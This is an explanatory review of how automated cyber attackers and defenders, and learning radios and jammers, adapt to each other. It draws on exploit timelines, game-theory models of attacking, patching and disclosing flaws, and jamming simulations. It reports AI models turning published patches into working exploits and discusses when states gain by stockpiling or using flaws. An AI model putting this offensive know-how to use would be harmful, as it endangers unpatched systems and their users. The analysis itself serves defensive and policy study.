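# Automated attackers and defenders that adapt to each other: evidence from cyber and electronic warfare

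## What it means for attackers and defenders to adapt to each other automatically

In cyber attack and defence, one party tries to make a computer system do what its owner does not want, and another tries to prevent it. In electronic warfare, one party tries to communicate or navigate using radio signals, and another tries to disrupt them. People used to make nearly all the decisions on both sides, but software now makes a growing share of them. Programs search code for flaws, write repairs, probe networks and move radios from one frequency to another.

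Co-adaptation means that attacker and defender each change in response to the other's changes. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, treat attack and defence by AI agents as "coupled adaptive processes", meaning that what one side learns changes the situation the other has to learn about. Both sides might improve, they might cycle through the same strategies, or one might gain a lasting advantage. The public evidence on these outcomes comes from very different sources, and much of it concerns contests in which only one side could adapt.

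### One vulnerability, from discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change meant to remove the vulnerability or prevent its use.

In May 2025 a researcher from the cybersecurity arm of Viettel, a Vietnamese telecommunications firm, won $100,000 at a hacking competition in Berlin for an exploit of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft released patches on 8 July. About ten days later security companies noticed a surge of attacks on SharePoint servers, and attackers targeted around 100 organisations in one weekend, according to the Reuters timeline in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025). The British security firm Sophos wrote that attackers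 had developed exploits that appeared to bypass the patches. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) acknowledged that the July update had only "partially addressed" the problem. The company issued an emergency update on 20 July. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency classed the attacked flaw as a variant of the one Microsoft had patched earlier that month, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero Day* (2025).

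Microsoft learned from the Berlin demonstration, and then again from the attacks. The attackers may well have learned from the first patch, since anyone can read a patch to find where the flaw was, but the timeline does not establish how they got around it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* counts at least two groups that used the flaw before the better patches of late July and three more that began afterwards.

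Those latecomers could succeed because organisations are slow to install patches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a digest of the company's yearly study of data breaches, reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as under active exploitation, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The public record of the SharePoint case describes people doing the work. Automation shortens the step from patch to exploit. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits at roughly $1,000 per exploit. The developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong,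 2026) reports that Google has since found, outside the laboratory, a tool built for this kind of work.

Attackers may not even need a patch to build an exploit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, recounts how an AI model found a flaw in an open-source web library that Anil Madhavapeddy maintains. Madhavapeddy gave an AI agent only a rough idea of where to look, and within a minute it had a working exploit against a test server. About ten minutes after the fix went public, probes for the same type of flaw appeared in the logs of his own web server. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one, because automated scanners constantly probe servers for common flaws. The fix was public for two weeks before users had a release that contained it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison's reaction that discovery at this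 rate looks incompatible with embargoes, the open-source custom of keeping a flaw quiet until a fix is ready.

Often the exploit comes before the patch, and the defender is the one learning from the opponent's move. Google's threat analysts track the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation. Help Net Security reports that this average was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025.

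Attackers may start trying to exploit a flaw well before they succeed, however. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, covers attacks on two flaws in PHP, a language that runs on many web servers. The first attempts came on 17 October 2026, four days before the patches, and mass activity followed soon after the patches. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports data from sensors that the company places on the internet to record attacks. The sensors logged 209,276 exploitation attempts between 21 and 28 October and two successes, both on the last day. Only sensors running vulnerable software could register a success, so the ratio is a poor measure of the danger to any particular server. But it does show that counting attempts is a poor way to measure how fast attackers have adapted.

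### One radio link, from transmission to a new channel

A radio link goes through a comparable exchange in far less time. The transmitter sends on a frequency that the receiver knows. The receiver can recover the message if the signal is strong enough relative to everything else on that frequency. Engineers express this as the ratio S/(N + J), where S is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, N is background noise and J is interference. A jammer is a transmitter that disrupts other people's radio signals by making J large.

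A jammer with limited power has to concentrate it on the frequencies its target is using, which it can find by detecting the target's transmissions. When the jamming starts, errors increase at the receiver and confirmations stop reaching the transmitter. The two radios then move to another channel, which they agreed on beforehand or negotiate on the spot, and the jammer has to search again. A cognitive radio can make this move without an operator because it senses the spectrum and changes its own frequency, power or timing. A jammer can automate its search in the same way.

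Each side can respond to the other without learning anything. A radio with the fixed rule "change channel when errors pass a threshold" learns only if experience changes that rule. Similarly, a program that works out which defences stop its opponents is learning, unlike one that simply installs every patch on arrival.

### Best response, equilibrium and learning by play

Suppose the radio has two channels and the jammer can jam one at a time. A player's best response is the strategy that does best against the other player's current strategy. If the jammer jams channel 1, the radio's best response is to use channel 2. The jammer's best response is then to jam channel 2, which sends the radio back to channel 1, and the cycle repeats without end. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In this game's equilibrium, both sides choose a channel at random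 with equal odds, and half the messages get through on average. With n channels, the jammer blocks an average of one message in n.

Real players seldom know the game well enough to calculate an equilibrium, so programs learn by playing. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. A radio might earn a point for each message delivered, and a jammer a point for each one blocked. If both learn at once, each one's experience becomes outdated because its opponent keeps changing.

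Self-play uses this difficulty to train learning systems, which play against each other or against copies of themselves, so that the opponent gets harder as the learner gets better. It has worked very well in chess and Go. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on the assumption that a version able to beat its predecessor can also beat all earlier versions.

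The assumption holds in what they call a transitive game, where every player v has a rating f(v) and the result of v against w depends only on the difference f(v) − f(w). It fails in rock-paper-scissors. The table gives the row player's score, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

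In rock-paper-scissors, a player that starts with rock and trains only to beat its latest version moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. It wins three times in a row against its newest opponent, but every row of the table adds up to zero, so it never does better against the full range of opponents. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and a player that only responds to the last move never settles on it.

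### Three things people call an arms race

*Steady improvement on both sides* means that each side's current version would beat the other's earlier versions, though the current attacker's success rate against the current defender may not change. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

*Cycling* is the rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which each side beats the opponent's latest strategy while neither improves against earlier ones. It can look like steady improvement, since in both cases the sides keep changing and the score between them may stay level. Testing the newest version against old opponents can distinguish the two, but the test can mislead if the collection of old opponents is too small. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a strategy that seems plainly beaten may belong to a cycle the observer has only partly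 seen. For example, someone who had only seen paper beat rock could mistake the change for progress.

Most games have both transitive and cyclic parts. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in the class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture this mixture as an upright top, where height represents overall strength and width represents the number of cycles at that strength. Both results concern symmetric games, where the two players have the same options. Attackers and defenders have different options, so the results apply directly only when each contestant plays both roles.

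In the game Core War, small programs share a simulated computer and try to crash one another, so each must attack and survive at once. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and revise such programs over successive rounds, and each new program had to defeat one or more earlier winners. Some programs formed cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Training against up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest one reduced the number of cycles by 77%. The programs also got better against human-written programs that were not used in training, even when they trained only against the latest winner. Cycling and real improvement therefore happened in the same runs. A defender outside the laboratory rarely has such a record of past opponents, because it would need a working copy of every attack used against it.

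*One side pulling ahead* means a change in the score or in what the score costs. The usual measure is the attack-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending on attack. Figures on exploitation and patching seem to show attackers pulling ahead, since they exploit vulnerabilities sooner while organisations take longer to patch them. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied patching data to Verizon, describes defenders working harder but still falling behind as the pace increases. But the same Verizon summary reports that the median organisation faced 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier, so patching may take longer because there is more to patch rather than because organisations work more slowly. Neither set of figures measures spending, so they are evidence that the gap in time has widened, but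 they don't establish that defence now costs more relative to attack.

### Why software and radio contests differ

Once a machine has a complete patch for an exploit, that exploit permanently stops working there and the attacker has to find something else. This pushes the contest in software towards lasting change. In radio, a jammed frequency can be used again as soon as the jammer moves away. Old moves therefore regain their value, which is necessary for the two sides to keep cycling through them.

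Cyber and electronic warfare differ only in degree in how long a defense lasts. Attackers got around the first SharePoint patch, old exploits keep working for years on systems that haven't been patched, and new code introduces new flaws. Radio engineers also make some gains that a jammer cannot undo by changing frequency, such as better error correction or antennas that reject signals from unwanted directions.

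Software and radio also differ in who can learn from a defensive move and how far an attack reaches. Any attacker in the world can learn of a flaw from its published patch, and an exploit for that flaw works on every unpatched copy of the program. When a radio changes channel, only those listening within range can find out, and a jammer affects only the receivers its signal reaches.

### Kinds of evidence, and whether both sides could move

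Formal models of when to attack and when to patch give exact answers, but the modeller chooses the moves, the costs and what each player can see, and so determines how freely both sides can adapt.

Simulations can let both sides learn, but many hold one side fixed, and this choice affects the results. In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained teams of attacking and defending programs on a simulated network, either one side at a time or both together. A side that trained against an unchanging opponent reached higher peak performance and held it longer. When both sides learned, performance fluctuated, with less extreme highs and lows. The experiments were small, with populations of ten programs and six trials.

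Contests pit real programs against each other under set rules. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, in which seven machines found flaws, patched their own software and attacked one another for nearly twelve hours. The machines could respond to each other, but only in ways their designers had built in.

A static target is a system under test whose defences do not change in response to the attack. Lee's Firefox experiment used a static target, as do most tests of automated hacking. An attacker can succeed against a static target without having general skill. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues also evolved programs against single, unchanging human-written opponents. Together, those programs defeated or tied 96% of the 294 human designs, but the average program defeated or tied only 28%, because each had specialised in the one opponent it trained on.

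In real attacks and real jamming, everyone is free to adapt, and people still do much of the adapting. Sources conflict on whether attackers moved away from email phishing as automated filters improved. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions the firm investigated, while attacks by telephone rose to 11%. In Verizon's larger collection of breaches, phishing held steady at 16%. The two sources cover different victims and may define phishing differently. Nobody can rerun the year with the old filters to see which source better describes how attackers responded.

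## Theory: when to attack, when to patch, and which side gains

A government agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to the maker so that its own country's computers can be patched, or keep it secret to attack a rival that runs the same software. Reporting usually gives up the attack, because the patch reaches the rival too. Formal models reduce this choice to a few numbers, such as the chance that the rival finds the same flaw, and show how the best choice depends on them. Most of the values are illustrative, so the results are better evidence about which factors matter than about how often real states attack.

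### A single choice between attack and defence

Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010), in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, describe two games between a pair of states. In the "cyber hawk" game, each state decides whether to attack or defend if it finds a particular flaw. A state that defends tells the maker, who fixes the flaw at once for everybody, and both states score 0. A state that attacks first scores 1 and its victim scores −1.

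Two numbers describe the states. The first, p, measures state 1's skill: it is the chance that state 1 finds the flaw first, and also the chance that state 2 then fails to find it. The second, q, is the chance that state 1 strikes first if both states hold the flaw and intend to attack. For two equal states, p and q are both 0.5, and the formulas give state 1 these average scores:

| | State 2 attacks | State 2 defends |
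|---|---|---|
| **State 1 attacks** | 0 | 0.25 |
| **State 1 defends** | −0.25 | 0 |

Attacking gives each state a better score whatever the other does, so both attack. If one state is both less skilled and slower to strike, it may do better to defend. But mutual defence is never an equilibrium. Suppose state 1 knows that state 2 reports every flaw it finds. If state 1 finds a flaw that is still open, it can infer that state 2 hasn't found it yet. Planning an attack then carries no risk, since the worst that can happen is that state 2 finds the flaw too and has it fixed for both.

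The other game is about whether to stockpile secret flaws or disclose them. Neither side attacks, but a secret flaw gives the state that holds it an advantage, and leaving it open harms society because criminals may find it too. Two equal states both stockpile as long as this harm is less than a third of the value of the advantage. Both would be better off if both disclosed, but neither gains by disclosing alone. When the harm is greater, one state discloses and the other stockpiles. The state that discloses tends to be the less skilled of the two.

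Moore and colleagues also varied the chance of rediscovery separately from skill. Both states attack under most conditions when rediscovery is unlikely, because a secret flaw is then worth more. Defence becomes more attractive when rediscovery is likely, since the rival may well strike first with the same flaw. The best figure they could find was that other people had independently rediscovered about 8% of Microsoft vulnerabilities before publication, which points towards attack.

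These results depend on strong simplifications. In the model, every attack succeeds, every patch works everywhere immediately, and the game ends after one choice. This means a state can't patch its own computers and then attack a rival that is slower to install the update.

### Waiting for a better moment

An attacker also has to decide when to strike. *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012) models a game of many rounds in which either of two states may discover a single flaw. A state that knows the flaw can keep developing its exploit to make the eventual attack more valuable, but each round of waiting gives the rival another chance to find the flaw. Once both know it, both attack immediately, because a state that waited would suffer its rival's attack without landing its own.

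Suppose only state 1 knows the flaw. If each further round of work adds no more than the one before, and the rival's chance of discovery stays constant, state 1 should keep waiting as long as

a₁(k + 1) − a₁(k) > p₂ × a₂(1).

The left side is the value that state 1's exploit gains from one more round of work after k rounds. On the right, p₂ is the chance that the rival discovers the flaw in that round, and a₂(1) is the damage the rival could do with a newly made exploit. In one of the paper's examples, the exploit gains 1 point per round until it reaches 5, the rival has a 20% chance of discovery per round, and the rival's new exploit would do 1 point of damage. Each round of waiting adds 1 point and carries an expected loss of 0.2 points, so state 1 waits until its exploit is fully developed.

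Waiting pays only if the state uses the time. Schramm and colleagues also consider a state whose own rules forbid it to attack, patch or develop anything for a fixed number of rounds after a discovery. Its expected score against an otherwise equal rival drops quickly. Beyond a certain delay, it couldn't break even if it were sure to discover the flaw immediately. (Their text puts this limit at five rounds and a caption puts it at nine.)

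They also conclude that deterrence is unstable in this game, because a state can't threaten to retaliate with an exploit that its rival's attack has just made useless. Large arsenals of other exploits, or the threat of a military response, might restore deterrence, but the model includes neither. It also gives both states perfect information about each other's discoveries, which real states try hard to conceal.

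Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider only the owner of an exploit. They call the chance that an unused exploit will still work in the next period its persistence, P. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work after the owner has used it. The owner doesn't control the stakes, which vary from one period to the next, but can choose a threshold T and use the exploit only when the stakes are at least that high. The value of the exploit is then

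V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

Here, s is the current stakes, G(T) is the average gain when the owner uses the exploit, and w is a discount factor that makes later gains worth less.

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. An owner who uses the exploit only on a 3 or higher has a two-thirds chance of using it each year, with an average gain of 4.5 per use. The formula gives a value of 3 / 0.52, or about 5.8. Using the exploit every year gives 5.5, and waiting for a 6 gives only 2.9. If persistence falls to 0.1 and stealth to 0.05, the owner should use the exploit immediately, whatever the stakes. Waiting is better when persistence is high, stealth is low, and a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest.

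Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four undisclosed flaws, and a fix for any of them could have weakened it, so its persistence was probably low. It escaped detection for 17 months, so its stealth was high. The stakes were also high. Under these conditions the model favours immediate use, which is apparently what happened. Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had little stealth, but Axelrod and Iliev attribute its haste to the high stakes. They estimated these qualities only roughly and after the events, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

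If AI tools help more people find the same flaws, rediscovery will become more likely. In both timing models, this is a reason to attack sooner, because the owner of an exploit can only use it or wait. In Moore and colleagues' cyber hawk game, it is a reason to defend, because a state can also have a dangerous flaw fixed.

### A game with patches, attacks and hidden knowledge

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a game in which a player can both patch and attack. Two players compete over many rounds, and neither knows whether the other has found a particular software flaw. Only a player that has found it can act, by attacking, patching, or stockpiling the flaw for later. Patching discloses the flaw to the other player, but the game continues because machines remain vulnerable until their owners install the patch. After disclosure, a player with an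 exploit can either attack or do nothing.

Five parameters describe each player's abilities:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Discovery, p | Chance of finding the flaw in a given round |
| Exploit reuse, q | Chance of capturing an exploit from an attack and being able to use it in the next round |
| Patching speed, h | Share of the player's vulnerable machines that it has patched a given number of rounds after disclosure |
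| Derivation delay, δ | Rounds the player needs to turn a published patch into an exploit |
| Attack gain, u | What the player gains by attacking in a given round |

Whatever one player gains the other loses. Both know all the parameters, so each can estimate how likely it is that the other has found the flaw. Let b be this probability. After a round without an attack it becomes

1 − (1 − b)(1 − p),

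and if the other player has just come under attack it becomes

1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)(1 − q),

before the attacker learns anything more from how the other player behaves. Including these beliefs in the description of the game let Bao and colleagues calculate an equilibrium by working backwards from the final round. Their program did this within seconds for games of up to 50 rounds.

### Why attacking and patching both give information away

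Under these formulas, an attack can greatly raise the chance that the opponent learns about the flaw. For example, an opponent might have a 1% chance of discovering the flaw in each round and a 90% chance of capturing an exploit used against it. After one round, the chance that it knows about the flaw is 1% if nobody attacks it and 1 − 0.99 × 0.1, or about 90%, if somebody does.

Exploit reuse means capturing an opponent's exploit and using it against others, including the original attacker. Bao and colleagues call this a "ricochet" attack. An attack delivers a working exploit to the victim's network, where monitoring software may record it. By 2017 researchers had automated parts of this process. Exploit reuse lets even a player that is poor at finding flaws retaliate, which gives the attacker a reason to hold back.

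A patch also reveals information, because an opponent can read it to find the flaw. By 2008, researchers had shown that software could sometimes derive an exploit from a patch automatically. Such an exploit is useful only until the other side has finished patching. The SharePoint attacks and the recent Firefox experiment both involved an interval between the release of a patch and its full installation.

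Disclosing a flaw also removes an opponent's reason to hold back. Bao and colleagues prove that once one player discloses a flaw, the other player's best response is to attack as soon as it has an exploit. Waiting could make sense before disclosure because an attack might reveal the exploit to a player that doesn't know the flaw, but the player that disclosed the flaw already knows it.

### When disclosure comes before attack, and when nobody attacks

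Bao and colleagues calculated the best strategies for two sets of parameters. In both, player 2 gains far more from an attack because player 1 has more to lose. Player 2 is also much better at capturing exploits.

| | Disclose, then attack: player 1 | Disclose, then attack: player 2 | Patch only: player 1 | Patch only: player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery chance per round | 50% | 50% | 80% | 1% |
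| Exploit-reuse chance | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Rounds to derive an exploit from a patch | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain per attack | 1 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

In the "disclose, then attack" case, player 1 does best to publish the patch immediately and attack two rounds later. If it attacked immediately, player 2 would probably capture the exploit and use it to do 20 times as much damage. Because player 1 patches faster than player 2, it can wait until its own machines are safe and attack while some of player 2's are still vulnerable. Disclosing flaws can therefore be part of an attack. Bao and colleagues note that the US National Security Agency has said it discloses 91% of the flaws it finds, but not whether it also uses them before or after disclosure.

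In the "patch only" case, both players patch when they find the flaw and neither attacks. Player 1 shouldn't attack because player 2 could reuse the exploit. Player 1 shouldn't stockpile either, since player 2 might eventually find the flaw and attack first. Disclosure is safe because player 2 would need 20 rounds to derive an exploit from the patch, and player 1 finishes patching before then.

Small changes to the model's assumptions bring the attacks back. When Bao and colleagues set the chance of exploit reuse to zero for both players, each attacked as soon as it found the flaw and continued until the end, because attacking brought a gain without revealing anything and waiting brought no gain. They then restored exploit reuse but let player 2 take 20 rounds to finish patching instead of 10. Player 1 attacked in this case because some of player 2's machines were still vulnerable after player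 1 had secured its own.

Bao and colleagues conclude that a player needs both exploit reuse and fast patching to prevent attacks. Their calculations support this for the "patch only" case, but they didn't search the full range of parameters to see how common such cases are. They also didn't vary the 20-round delay in deriving an exploit, the parameter that recent AI tools affect most directly. If player 2 could derive an exploit in one round, player 1 would be exposed while it was still patching. Disclosure would then harm player 1 more, though if it stockpiled instead, player 2 might still find the flaw.

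The "patch only" case is a counterexample to the idea that somebody must always attack. Bao and colleagues attribute to Moore and colleagues the stronger claim that whoever discovers a vulnerability first should always attack. In their earlier paper, Moore and colleagues claim only that at least one side has an incentive to be aggressive, and even this assumes that attacks reveal nothing and that a patch ends the game.

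The length of the game also affects when players attack. Bao and colleagues varied the number of rounds from 1 to 15, using the parameters of the "disclose, then attack" case. In a two-round game, player 1 disclosed in the first round and attacked in the second. With three or more rounds, it disclosed in the first and waited until the third to attack. Bao and colleagues infer that short games make players more aggressive because an attack has less time to have bad consequences for the attacker. This would help explain why models with a single choice produce so much attacking. However, the evidence comes from one set of parameters and isn't entirely consistent, since in a one-round game player 1 only patched while player 2 attacked.

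### What the game leaves out

Bao and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their game covers one vulnerability at a time and treats vulnerabilities as independent. The players are rational, know one another's abilities and don't try to deceive, whereas a real player might avoid attacking for a while so that opponents underestimate its skill. The players also have unlimited resources, so writing an exploit never takes staff away from writing a patch. Patching in the game brings no benefit beyond preventing losses.

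Some of these assumptions may suit machines better than governments. *Autonomous Computer Security Game* (Bao, 2018) studies games in which every player is an algorithm, as in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. The 2017 paper replays data from that contest to see whether a better strategy would have raised one team's score. A designer can program a machine to follow an equilibrium strategy, but the machine still has to estimate its opponents' abilities, and if those estimates are wrong, the strategy may be wrong too.

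*Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (Goohs, Savin and colleagues, 2024) adds many vulnerabilities and limited budgets. Each side tries to choose the most valuable set of vulnerabilities to patch or exploit within its budget. If the defender patches the obvious set, the attacker does better by choosing other vulnerabilities, which gives the defender a reason to change its choice too. In the paper's examples, these best responses eventually repeat in a cycle. The players are in equilibrium if they choose at random among the strategies in the cycle, with the right probabilities.

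Goohs and colleagues also argue that public severity scores for vulnerabilities encourage this second-guessing. Defenders use the scores to decide what to patch first, and attackers can use the same scores to predict those decisions.

This cycling resembles the jammer and radio that keep switching between two channels in response to each other. It is less obvious in Bao and colleagues' game, where each machine has only one flaw and a patch removes it permanently. When there are many flaws and too little money to fix them all, defenders must keep choosing which ones to leave unpatched, so cycles can occur in software even though individual patches last.

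Other models relax the assumptions about timing and deception. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* points out that real attackers can act at any hour, while a company's security staff often have to wait until their work won't disrupt the business. Models that give both sides equal rounds leave out this advantage. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* includes a defender who mixes decoys with real machines and rearranges them at regular intervals. The attacker's chance of identifying a real machine is 1 − e^(−κt), where t is the time since the last change and κ is how fast the attacker learns. Each change resets this chance to zero, so the defender gains by making the attacker's old knowledge useless, much as a radio does when it changes channel.

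### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

A model of one flaw can't show which side gains when attackers and defenders both become better at finding thousands of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, address this with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D. For a chosen level of success S*, they measure the balance as

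R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}.

This is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment the attacker would need to reach that level of success. A larger ratio means attack is easier.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance between attack and defence can change as spending grows. Earlier writers often treated it as a fixed ratio, so an attacker that needed $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. But half a border wall is of little use because the attacker can go around it, so paying for the second half may more than double the value of the defence. Germany exploited such a gap when it invaded France in 1940, because the French fortifications on the Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border.

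Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a similar pattern in software. When both sides start finding more vulnerabilities, the attacker benefits first because it finds many that the defender has missed. As both continue to improve, the defender eventually finds nearly all of them. In an article for War on the Rocks, a website about defence and foreign policy, they describe an end point where the defender has found every discoverable vulnerability and the attacker has nothing left to exploit.

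Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability x, independently of each other. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker is left with 100 × x × (1 − x) usable flaws on average.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws left to the attacker | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
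| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The average number of flaws an attacker can use begins to fall once each side finds more than half of all flaws. But if an attack needs only one flaw to succeed, the defender gains little until it finds almost all of them. So the point at which more investment favours defence depends heavily on what counts as success.

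The calculation also shows that the argument holds only if the supply of flaws is limited, the defender's search keeps pace with the attacker's, and finding a flaw leads to a fix on the machines that matter. Organisations are slow to install patches, so better discovery alone may not bring the later stage that favours defence any closer. New code can also add flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect the pattern everywhere. They think missile defence probably doesn't meet the conditions, but defence against drone swarms might.

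A partial shift from strong attack towards strong defence could also leave both sides worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both are best off when defence has a large advantage. They are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and wars are large. A large attacking advantage makes war likely, but also shorter and cheaper. The model concerns wars between states, and the costs of cyberattacks may not follow the same pattern.

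### An attacking advantage that compounds

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about rare losses that affect a whole financial system. Both work for the US Federal Reserve, but the paper presents only their own views. They consider financial firms whose AI agents all depend on the same model. One attack on that model could affect every firm, so an attacker gains more from it as more firms adopt the model.

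They separate losses that firms can detect and reverse from losses that nobody can undo, such as the corruption of a ledger that records final payments. Detection limits the reversible losses, but it has to improve as fast as the attacker does. If the attacker's capability grows at rate g and the defender discounts future costs at rate r, the total cost of keeping up is

C / (r − g),

where C is the cost per period at the start. This total rises without limit as g approaches r. Removing a dangerous capability altogether has a one-off cost, however good the attacker later becomes. An AI agent that has no authority to make irreversible payments can't make them for an attacker.

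In their numerical example, C is 0.5, r is 0.1 and removal costs 2. Detection costs 5 in total if the attacker doesn't improve, and 50 if the attacker improves at a rate of 0.09. A defender with a budget of 8 can afford detection only if the attacker improves at a rate of 0.0375 or less. Nagaraj and Lee caution that detection and removal have different benefits, since detection limits reversible losses and removal prevents irreversible ones. The comparison therefore shows which costs become unaffordable, but not how much safety each dollar buys.

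The attacker's advantage compounds because detection has no effect on the irreversible losses in this model. Their likelihood grows with the attacker's capability unless the defender removes the dangerous capability or reduces access to it. Nagaraj and Lee represent this partial prevention as a stock, x, and make the danger proportional to

a × e^(−θx),

where a is the attacker's capability and θ is the effectiveness of prevention. If a grows exponentially, x needs to grow only at the steady rate g/θ to hold the danger constant, whereas detection has to grow exponentially too. But a more capable attacker may also open up new ways to cause irreversible harm. Prevention then has to offset these as well, and its cost advantage over detection stops growing without limit.

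They also let capability and prevention affect each other. Prevention slows the attacker's progress by leaving less to exploit, and that progress erodes prevention by creating new openings. Depending on where the two sides start, the danger either shrinks towards zero or grows without limit. The boundary between these outcomes passes through the point where the defender adds prevention as fast as the attacker erodes it. A defender that adds prevention faster can contain a more capable attacker.

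In this race, Nagaraj and Lee hold the defender's rate of work and the attacker's underlying growth rate constant, so neither side changes its strategy over time. They leave a full game in which both sides respond strategically as an open problem. In a separate calculation, they let the attacker choose once how much capability to build. Prevention then helps both by making each attack less dangerous and by making capability less worth building. All their numbers are illustrative.

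### Why the two models reach different conclusions

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender can eventually win because there are only so many flaws to find and each fix lasts. Nagaraj and Lee's detection system never reaches that point, because the attacker keeps improving and old detection methods stop working. Nagaraj and Lee also model the permanent removal of a dangerous capability, which is much closer to Garfinkel and Dafoe's patch and also favours defence. The two models agree more than their headline results suggest, because in both, lasting repairs help the defender and a growing supply of new openings hurts it.

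The two papers also measure different outcomes and make different assumptions about growth. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attackers and defenders scale up together. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the attacker's capability grows exponentially and ask what it would cost to keep up. They also focus on losses so severe that one successful attack may be enough, the same condition that required the defender in the 100-flaw calculation to find nearly every flaw. Their result depends on the assumption that detection can't prevent an irreversible loss. If a monitor could stop a payment before it became final, detection would regain some of its value.

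Current data on vulnerabilities don't show which model is more accurate. Verizon reported a rise in critical vulnerabilities, which may mean that better tools are uncovering a limited stock of old flaws, as in the early stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, or that new software and more capable attackers are creating openings faster than anyone can close them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same code over several years and measure whether each round of searching finds fewer serious flaws.

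## Models and simulations of radios and jammers that learn

Researchers may need years to find out which side is gaining in a contest over software flaws. A radio and a jammer have only a few possible moves and can play thousands of rounds in a minute, so a computer can simulate their contest many times. The results of these simulations depend heavily on whether each side learns faster than its opponent changes.

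### Ten channels and a jammer that blocks two

In a textbook game, a radio sends each message on one of ten channels and a jammer blocks two. If the radio chooses at random with equal odds, 80% of its messages get through on average, whichever two channels the jammer picks.

The radio can't guarantee itself more than this. A jammer that knows how often the radio uses each channel will block the two it uses most. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the radio uses those two, the share of messages that gets through is

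1 − (p₁ + p₂).

The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the two largest must add up to at least 0.2. They add up to exactly 0.2 when all ten are equal, so the radio's equilibrium strategy is to choose uniformly at random.

Suppose the radio sends half its messages on a favourite channel and divides the rest equally among the other nine, so that each of the nine carries one message in 18. A jammer that has learned this habit blocks the favourite and any one of the others, which stops 1/2 + 1/18 of the messages, or about 56%. A jammer that keeps choosing at random still blocks only 20%, so the habit makes jamming more effective only once the jammer has learned it.

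A jammer's habits can also work against it. If it always blocks the same two channels, a radio that notices can get every message through. Say the jammer moves to a new pair every T rounds, and the radio chooses at random for the L rounds it needs to work out which channels to avoid. As long as L is smaller than T, the radio loses on average

20% × L / T

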